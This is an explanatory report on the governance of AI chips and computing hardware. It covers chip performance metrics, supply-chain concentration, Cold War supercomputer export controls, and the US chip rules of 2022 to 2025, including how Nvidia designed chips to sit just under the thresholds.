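# International governance of AI chips and computing hardware to December 2026

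## AI chips, computing power and the risks that oversight is meant to reduce

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers of the most capable AI models need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make. Governments have found these chips easier to control than software or know-how. The United States restricts their sale to China and some other countries, and some members of Congress want exported chips to include a way to check their location. The European Union places duties on companies whose models took more than a certain amount of computation to train. Some of these measures address dangers that AI could pose to whole societies, while others are meant to hold back a rival state's armed forces or industry. Officials often claim both purposes for the same rule.

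### What the chips do

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor for the arithmetic of neural networks, the type of program behind almost all current AI. A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights. The computer multiplies an input by these weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, to produce an output. An AI chip can do many thousands of these multiplications at a time, while an ordinary processor does a few. The best-known AI chip is the H100, from the US company Nvidia. It is no longer the newest, and by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Analysts still use it as a yardstick. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million "H100-equivalents",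 a unit that compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

A single chip cannot hold a large model. NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes of memory for the H100, so a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill 25 H100s, leaving no memory for computation. Developers therefore join chips into a cluster, which runs as one system. Eight H100s typically share a server, where a dedicated link carries data between them at 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times the speed of the standard connection in the same machine. Fast network cables then join the servers. These links matter nearly as much as the chips, because a chip sits idle until it receives results from other chips.

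Computing power, or compute, is needed both to train an AI model and to use it. During training, software feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. During use, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers requests. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but a popular service gives billions of answers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) collected company estimates, some already several years old, that put inference at 60 to 90 percent of AI computing.

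Regulators have nevertheless concentrated on training, because the amount of compute used there indicates fairly well what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and weights, a pattern they call scaling laws. Developers have acted on this pattern by using more compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. However, scaling laws predict particular skills poorly, and some skills appear suddenly.

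### How to measure a chip and a training run

The computing used in a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The EU AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. A training run might total 10^25 FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second, which manufacturers confusingly write as FLOPS.

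US export controls rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the control list by the US agency that writes and enforces these rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because each multiplication and addition together count as two operations. Bit length is the length in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

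NVIDIA's data sheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk indicating that the figure relies on sparsity, a feature that NVIDIA says doubles the chip's performance by exploiting regular gaps in a network's weights. The US rule disregards sparsity, which leaves about 989 trillion. That figure already counts multiplication and addition separately, so it equals 2 × MacTOPS, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different number format.

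In the February 2025 text, the strictest category began at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also fell into it if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) reached 5.92, which meant an area of 270 square millimetres or less. This second test covered small, dense chips that a buyer could combine in place of a large one.

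The length of a training run depends on the total computation it needs and the combined speed of the chips. At peak, one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations in a day, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes some 117,000 chip-days. Real runs fall short of peak. If the chips averaged 40 percent of peak, 10,000 H100s would finish in about 29 days and 1,000 would need nearly ten months. A shortage of chips therefore delays a developer well before it makes training a model impossible.

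### Who makes them

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factories to make them. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, which include the H100) at over 90 percent, using figures from 2021 to 2023. That count excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a sponsored graphic, includes them and measures shipments by computing capacity. It puts Nvidia's share at about 65.5 percent of the total from five large suppliers in the last quarter of 2025. Google's share works out at roughly 22 percent and the Chinese company Huawei's at roughly 3 percent.

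Chip factories use light to print designs onto silicon, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and ASML of the Netherlands was their only maker when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC of Taiwan owns most of the factories that use them to make AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. These are the oldest market-share figures cited here for the supply chain, and the most likely to be out of date.

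Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of revenue from this memory in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung at 33 percent and Micron of the United States at 18 percent, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The order could change soon. Samsung gained twelve percentage points, as Shaik (2026) reported from a Counterpoint Research analysis in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026*, and SK hynix's share fell from 58 percent one quarter earlier.

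Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work itself, and specialist assembly firms, the largest of them also Taiwanese, do the rest. Server makers then mount the packaged chips on boards with power, cooling and network links. Taiwan's Foxconn is the biggest server maker, though many of the machines carry a US brand such as Dell.

A few American companies own most of the finished machines. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google held the most. An Epoch AI analyst's best guess was that three of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together had under 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a government can ask who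 is using a chip when it is rented out as well as when it is sold.

### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make hardware a suitable target for oversight: outsiders can detect it, its holder can keep others from using it, it can be measured, and few firms supply it. Data, algorithms and skilled people lack some or all of these properties.

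Large clusters are hard to hide because they draw so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced needs more than 25 megawatts for the servers alone. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips together need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. Satellite images show a data centre's building and cooling plant, but not whether the machines inside are training a model or serving web pages, and most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. An owner could also put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, at extra cost, or spread a training run over many smaller sites if the methods for that improve.

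Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Access to published ideas can't be cut off in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. But a government that lets a chip leave the country then depends on the new holder to control its use. Controlling chips also gives only limited control over a finished model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, so a great many people could run a stolen or freely published model.

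Chips have performance ratings, so regulators can write rules in numerical terms. Applicants for a US licence to export AI chips must state the shipment's total TPP (total processing performance) and attach a purchase order, and the Bureau of Industry and Security generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. Regulators have no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Rules must define the performance measure carefully, because the H100's speed is 989 trillion or 3,958 trillion operations per second depending on number format and sparsity. Ratings measure computing capacity, which is only loosely related to danger. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, and a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, may be hazardous at a small scale.

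One country's rules on AI chips can take effect worldwide because chip production is concentrated in a few places. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, chip factories and packaging firms had to presume that an advanced processor fell in the strictest category unless, for example, an approved designer vouched for its rating. Such a rule is workable only when there are few factories to watch. Concentration also leaves the United States dependent on Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean cooperation, and it may not last, because a country cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own. Some critics of the US controls argue that they speed up China's efforts to do so, while others reply that China began those efforts long before. Huawei's share in late 2025 was only 3 percent, but it lies outside the supply chain that the United States and its partners control.

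### Which risks, and whose

"Systemic risk" has a legal meaning in the EU. According to the European Commission's page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models on record. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. As the most advanced models improve, a capability that once counted as high-impact can stop qualifying.

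The definition does not specify which harms a developer should look for. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess four harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation.

Outside EU law, people use the term more loosely for any harm from the most capable AI that could spread across a society or beyond it. Most of the scenarios involve either large-scale misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or mass surveillance, or loss of control, in which developers cannot stop a system from pursuing goals they did not intend. The looser sense also covers models that have not been released, while the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research,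 development or prototyping before their release on the market. Sastry and colleagues argue that a dangerous model could do harm while its developer runs it only internally, perhaps worse harm, since it may have easier access to private code and to its own weights. Oversight of compute could in principle cover models before release.

Many chip controls have a different target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified its October 2022 chip rule by citing China's defence modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", the joining of civilian and military technology. The rule also restricted chip-making equipment, so it targeted China's chip industry as well as its military. The two kinds of measure differ in who has to comply. A duty to report large training runs applies to a developer in California, whereas a ban on sales to China does not restrict what that developer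 can train.

In practice, these aims overlap. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. It also provided for checks on cloud companies' foreign customers, which others had already proposed as a way to close a gap in the export controls. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its rule on the worldwide spread of advanced models and large clusters as protecting "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a phrase broad enough to cover both a rival's army and terrorists' misuse of a model. It is disputed whether controls aimed at a rival also lower systemic risk. They may keep hardware from reckless developers abroad, but they do not restrain those at home and may damage relations between the states whose agreement any worldwide limit would need.

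### The tools

Governments repeatedly use the same four instruments. The least selective is to refuse exports to everyone in a country or to named buyers. This appeals to governments because it requires little knowledge of what the buyer intends, but it stops harmless uses along with harmful ones. Licensing with conditions is more selective. The seller may ship a stated quantity to a stated customer, who accepts limits on resale, location or use.

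Reporting duties require a company to tell the government about an activity that remains legal. A developer might have to declare a training run above a set number of FLOP, a data-centre owner might have to report the size and location of a cluster, and a cloud company might have to identify a large customer. The weakness of these duties is that the government relies on what the company chooses to tell it. Physical or technical verification provides an independent check. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, satellite images can be used to monitor sites, and functions built into a chip can help establish its location. Verification is the least developed of the four approaches, but the others depend on it, since a licence that forbids resale is hard to enforce if nobody can find out where the chips went.

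## Controls on supercomputers and chip-making tools before 2022

Western governments faced most of these problems decades before anyone trained a large AI model. At that time they worried about supercomputers, which engineers could use to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft.

### CoCom and the arrangement with Japan

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. Members kept a common list of restricted goods, and any member could block another's exports. Members could also ask for exceptions, and CoCom approved some for computers. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, has a table of these approvals.

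CoCom was not based on a treaty. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports (onward sales from the first buyer's country to another), according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, and smugglers got mainframes and even supercomputers through. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), judges CoCom more favorably, citing the very poor state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed as evidence of its effect. That evidence is weak, since central planning alone may have held the industry back.

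In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales to non-Communist countries as well. By 1991 they defined a supercomputer as a machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to a White House statement in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), the two governments consulted each other before each sale to a country of concern, such as one that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sale required strict safeguards against misuse. Some safeguards restricted who could use a machine, wherever it was. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), a memo once classified secret, refers to an international regime that already barred nationals of CoCom's target countries from access. CoCom's purpose was to hold back a rival bloc, while the arrangement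 with Japan was also meant to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

Even two exporters could disagree about the limit. In 1993 the United States raised it to 2,000 MTOPS on its own. Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, an opinion piece from the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons-related exports, later reported that the State Department had proposed ending the agreement unless Japan loosened its controls.

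### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It targets no particular country, and its members include Russia but not China.

To add or change an entry on the common list, a member submits a proposal, experts from the member governments work on the technical wording, and a plenary meeting, usually in December, adopts the result if every member agrees. The World Trade Organization describes these decisions as politically binding, meaning that no treaty obliges governments to carry them out. A majority therefore couldn't force an outvoted member to stop selling, and the list is of little use if an important supplier ignores it. But requiring unanimity lets any member block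 a change, which has been a bigger problem since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Each government then writes the list into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Under the founding text of the Wassenaar Arrangement, each state is solely responsible for approving or refusing a transfer, so members cannot veto each other's exports as they could under CoCom. Members report transfers of the most sensitive items twice a year and refusals within 60 days, but one member may still make a sale that another has just refused.

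Updates to the computer entry were slow. The United States proposed a new limit in April 2005, the members adopted it in December, and US rules changed the following April. Another increase, agreed in December 2009, had to wait until February 2011 for the President's report to Congress, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. US law required that report, so the need for consensus among members explains only part of the slowness.

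### Country tiers and delivery checks

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, an approach it tried again for AI chips in 2025. A country's tier depended on its relations with the United States, its adherence to agreements against weapons proliferation, and the risk that computers sent there would be passed on to someone else.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence in 1996 |
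| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for all buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Exports essentially prohibited |

In tier 3 the seller had to judge whether its customer was civilian or military, and this soon went wrong. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16, now Sarov, reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences. Russia refused to return them and, after two years of talks, moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a computer that US officials traced to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army. That computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

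Reports of such evasion prompted Congress to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). President Clinton had twice threatened a veto, but on 18 November 1997 he signed the changes into law as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. (McLoughlin and Fergusson partly credit the Cox committee, a House inquiry into technology transfers to China, but the House created that committee only in 1998.)

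Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce and the other security agencies had ten days to object in writing, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. After delivery, officials had to verify how the buyer was using the machine.

Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned that the notices could cause "a bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* disputed this, citing the government's own estimate of about two affected exports a week. That estimate was too low. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 938 proposed exports in its report *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Most went ahead without a licence.

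The visits were harder to complete, and officials carried out 104, about 27 percent of those the act required for fiscal 1998. William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, had objected that the duty to check machines above 2,000 MTOPS would run "in perpetuity", and by 2000 a single mass-market processor exceeded that threshold. In January 2002 the backlog stood at about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer fast enough to need a licence. An assistant secretary of commerce also testified that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced machines. The checks therefore gave Washington a partial view at best, and the least information about China, the country that worried Congress most.

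### The rising limit

The limits did not last either. The Clinton administration announced increases in the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000 and 28,000 that August, when it also removed the separate, lower limit for military buyers. The limit rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and, under President Bush, to 190,000 a year later, 27 times the 1996 level. The internationally agreed threshold lagged behind. In March 2002 the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), the forerunner of the Bureau of Industry and Security, raised the threshold on the US control list to the agreed level of 28,000, although exporters could already ship machines of up to 190,000 to most tier 3 buyers without a licence.

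Officials chose each new limit by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and set the limit just above that. The 190,000 MTOPS limit matched a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips. One argument for this method is that no government can keep track of a product that factories make by the tens of thousands each month. But the method ignores what a computer of a given speed can be used for, and dangerous uses don't become less dangerous when desktop computers get faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson list nuclear blast simulation at roughly 10,500 to 21,000 MTOPS, and they cite a report that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS Cray supercomputer.

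### What clusters did to the limits

In December 2000 GAO judged the whole system ineffective. The rules controlled individual machines, so buyers could get round them by linking smaller computers that needed no licence, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Clemson University in South Carolina and a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, each had a cluster. The necessary software was widely available, and linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

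A cluster was an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. It ran slower than the combined speed of its machines because they spent time handing out tasks and exchanging results. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters also took a lot of manual work to run. Some specialists told GAO that certain problems could not be split among machines, so limits on single computers might still work for those problems. That exception does not apply to AI training, which developers routinely split among thousands of chips.

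GAO also criticised how the administration had justified its increases. A 1998 study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the President's August 2000 report covered 22 of them. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the problems with the controls, but gave GAO no evidence of a comprehensive review.

GAO gathered 12 ideas for improving or replacing the system but did not assess whether any was feasible. One was to control the switches and interface cards that connect computers, but manufacturers around the world already sold these cheaply. Another was to tag exported machines and monitor them remotely, much as some members of Congress now want to do with AI chips. Officials pointed out that the buyer would have to cooperate and might tamper with the device, and that monitoring could not reveal which application the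 computer was running. Others wanted to end the controls on these computers, including President Clinton, who said so in January 2001 and kept them only because the 1997 act required it.

### A new measure in 2006

MTOPS had also become a poor way to rate a single machine. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of memory and internal connections. It also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors performed in bulk for multimedia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this could overstate a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

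The replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), adds up the weighted speeds of a computer's processors:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other. Vector processors get the higher weight because vector machines were found to do more useful work for the same peak speed, though the Bureau calls 0.3 a "rough approximation". A computer needed a licence above 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which is about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector computer and 2.5 trillion for any other.

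The new formula separated specialised supercomputers from ordinary machines better than MTOPS had, but it did not solve the problem of clusters. Officials took the Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers as a sign of what was available abroad, and set the limit accordingly.

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, was again dissatisfied. Commerce had licensed 29 computers for tier 3 countries since 2002, with extensive conditions. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that all but one could now be exported without a licence or conditions. The Defense Department replied that such systems last three to six years, so many were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer finds useful may still have military value to another country.

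APP is poorly suited to measuring AI computing because it leaves out operations below 64 bits, and developers train neural networks largely with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. TPP, the later US measure for AI chips, counts those shorter operations. The APP limit also kept rising and later reached 29 weighted teraflops, nearly 40 times the 2006 figure.

### From finished computers to chip factories

Two decisions at the end of the 2010s shifted attention from computers to the making of chips. The first concerned ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to ship one to China. The Dutch government granted a licence for a Chinese customer in 2018 but did not renew it when it expired in mid-2019. Press reports attributed the change to pressure from the US government.

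This refusal needed no vote at Wassenaar, because the members had agreed long before that such tools required an export licence, and each member decides for itself whether to grant one. One government could act alone and still be effective because ASML had no competitor. China's chipmakers also had a less convenient workaround than the buyers of supercomputers. They could still buy ASML's older machines and use them to print the finest patterns in several passes, but this cost more and produced more defective chips. The refusal held back advanced chips for phones as much as chips for AI.

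The second decision came in May 2019, when the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers to whom exporters may not ship US-controlled goods without a licence. Huawei designed its own chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC could keep supplying them because US law generally covered a foreign-made product only if US parts made up more than a quarter of its value.

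The United States closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which dates from the Cold War. The rule extends US controls to goods made abroad directly from certain US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them, even if the goods contain no US parts. For decades it covered only sensitive goods bound for particular countries. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended it to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with US equipment, and in August to chips designed by other companies if Huawei was a party to the sale. Practically every advanced chip factory used US equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

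Huawei designed AI chips as well as phones and network equipment, and the rule cut it off from the best chip factories. It did so without the agreement of Taiwan or any other government, whereas common controls under CoCom and Wassenaar had required governments to agree. But the rule applied only to Huawei and its listed affiliates, so most other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best AI chips or have TSMC make chips they had designed.

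## The US chip rules of 2022 and 2023 and the allies that followed

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the kind of restriction it had placed on Huawei to all of China. It stopped sales of the best AI chips to Chinese buyers and cut off China's more advanced chip factories from US tools, parts and staff. The Bureau acted without other governments and did not first publish a draft for comment. The United States has since spent four years closing gaps in the rule and pressing its allies to adopt matching rules.

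### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mostly military reasons for its rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It argued that China was using advanced computers to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. At a briefing six days later, officials described a wider aim, tying the rule to a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Both aims concern a rival state rather than systemic risk.

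A chip needed a licence if it met two limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) had to be 4,800 or more, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips, excluding ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the company's leading AI chip until the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4 percent above the first limit. Its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the second limit. Officials had set the limits just low enough to cover an existing product, whereas in the 1990s they had set supercomputer limits just above the next mass-market machine.

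Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and so the same TPP of 4,992. Its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Chinese distributor's specifications reported by Euronews (2022). The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so the slower link alone kept the A800 outside it. The rule also covered chips that a buyer could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia stated that nobody could do this with the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with the same reduction in link speed, kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

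A slower link slows training somewhat, because chips wait longer for each other's results. But the cut applied to the connection between chips in the same server, and the cables between servers were already much slower. Programmers can also have chips compute while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

A chip below the rule's limits still needed a licence if the seller knew it was going into a Chinese "supercomputer", which the rule defined as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second in no more than 41,600 cubic feet. At Nvidia's published 64-bit speeds, roughly 5,000 A800s in that space would qualify. A buyer could avoid the licence requirement by spreading the machines over a larger space or by not telling the seller what they were for.

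The Bureau adopted a presumption of denial for most chip exports, so it refuses licence applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them. It also used the foreign direct product rule to extend the limits beyond goods shipped from the United States to chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. A Chinese company that had used US software to design a chip above the limits needed a US licence even to send the design out of China for manufacture.

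### Tools, factories and people

The rule's other half dealt with China's ability to make its own chips. Exporters needed a licence to send certain chip-making tools to China at all. They also needed one to send anything under US jurisdiction, down to a spare part, to a Chinese factory that they knew was making chips above any of these levels:

- processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the chip;
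- flash memory with 128 layers or more;
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or finer.

A seller of chip-making equipment also needed a licence if it did not know what the factory produced. This reversed the usual rule, under which a seller who lacks this knowledge may ship without a licence.

Finally, the rule restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies. They needed a licence to ship equipment to such a factory, arrange its shipment or service it, even if the equipment was wholly foreign. US law allows the government to control what Americans do in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau reasoned that advanced chips could help make such weapons, and that China's merging of civilian and military work made it hard to tell which chips would be used that way. Within days, ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later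 the Bureau largely exempted Americans employed by companies from allied countries, so the provision now limits ASML much less.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year. In the successor rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it defended the lack of notice by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile tools and components. Chinese buyers later stockpiled Dutch machines because the Netherlands took almost a year to follow the US.

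### The rule of October 2023

The Bureau's new rule, released on 17 October 2023, dropped the link limit, so the TPP of the A800 and H800 was enough on its own to require a licence. The Bureau also added a limit on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic circuitry. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was to keep companies from selling several small chips in place of a large one. The rule also created a second, less strict category below the first. The Bureau's reason for the changes, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that chips under the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

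Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the computing circuitry switched off. The silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so the H20's performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

| Category | What the rule requires | The H20 |
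| --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP too low |
| Strictest | TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| Second | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800, density from 1.6 to under 5.92 | TPP too low, by 32 |
| Second | TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density too low |

The H20 fell below the threshold in the third test by little more than 1 percent. It fell below the threshold in the fourth because the definition counts all the logic area, including parts that Nvidia had disabled. A smaller chip with the same TPP and a logic area of 740 square millimetres or less would have needed a licence.

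With no limit on link speed, Nvidia could also give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. In 2022 it had slowed the link and kept the arithmetic speed, but for the H20 it cut the arithmetic speed and kept the fast link. The H20 also had more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes to 80, and read it faster. A model has to read its weights from memory to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when serving users. This made the H20 good for serving users, though it was poor for training. The limits covered only arithmetic and area, so Nvidia could export the H20 without a licence until Washington separately required one in April 2025.

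Exporters could ship second-category data-centre chips to China if they notified the Bureau 25 days beforehand and the government did not object. The same procedure applied to the fastest gaming cards, while slower cards were exempt from these controls. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes the two categories as the most powerful data-centre chips and weaker ones that could still train large AI systems.

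The rule also required licences for exports to more than 40 further countries, including Gulf states and Vietnam, because the Bureau feared that chips would move on from them to China. It presumed approval for most of these countries, but denial for countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China and Russia.

Chinese companies could no longer avoid the limits by building data centres abroad, because selling chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau now required a licence, wherever the chips were going. The Bureau was concerned that Chinese cloud companies might set up servers in a third country and train models there. But the provision covered only the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent computing from someone else's data centre.

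The 2023 rule also gave US officials more information about lawful trade. Exporters had to identify controlled chips on commercial invoices, which made it harder for resellers abroad to claim they did not know the chips were controlled. The government got a record of what left the country and to whom it went, but not of how buyers used it.

### Memory and contract factories

By 2024 Chinese companies were designing AI chips that competed with the H20, and they depended on foreign suppliers for two parts of them. One was high-bandwidth memory, most of which came from South Korean companies. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau required a licence to send it to China, using a new measure:

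memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

The control applied to memory stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves up to 819 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, a density of around 7, and the Bureau noted that every stack then in production was over the limit. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea. The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, which the Bureau judged by the processor's rating, so H20 chips could still be exported to China with their 96 gigabytes of memory.

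The same package added about 140 companies to the Entity List and imposed new tool controls, some of which also applied to equipment made abroad. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

The other dependence was on TSMC. In October 2024, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a part that TSMC had made. Another Chinese company had apparently placed the order. TSMC could in principle have refused it, but a contract manufacturer receives a design and a customer's name, which may not reveal who will use the chip.

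In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's due-diligence rule shifted the burden of proof to the factories. A factory must now presume that an advanced processor falls in the strictest category unless a trusted party vouches for it. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an A100 has 54 billion), provided the factory itself or an approved company packages it outside China. A factory can count transistors for itself, whereas TPP depends on what the designer claims. This is probably the best-targeted of the US chip rules because it puts the check at a point that almost every advanced chip passes through, although it has no effect on factories inside China.

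### Why the allies acted outside Wassenaar

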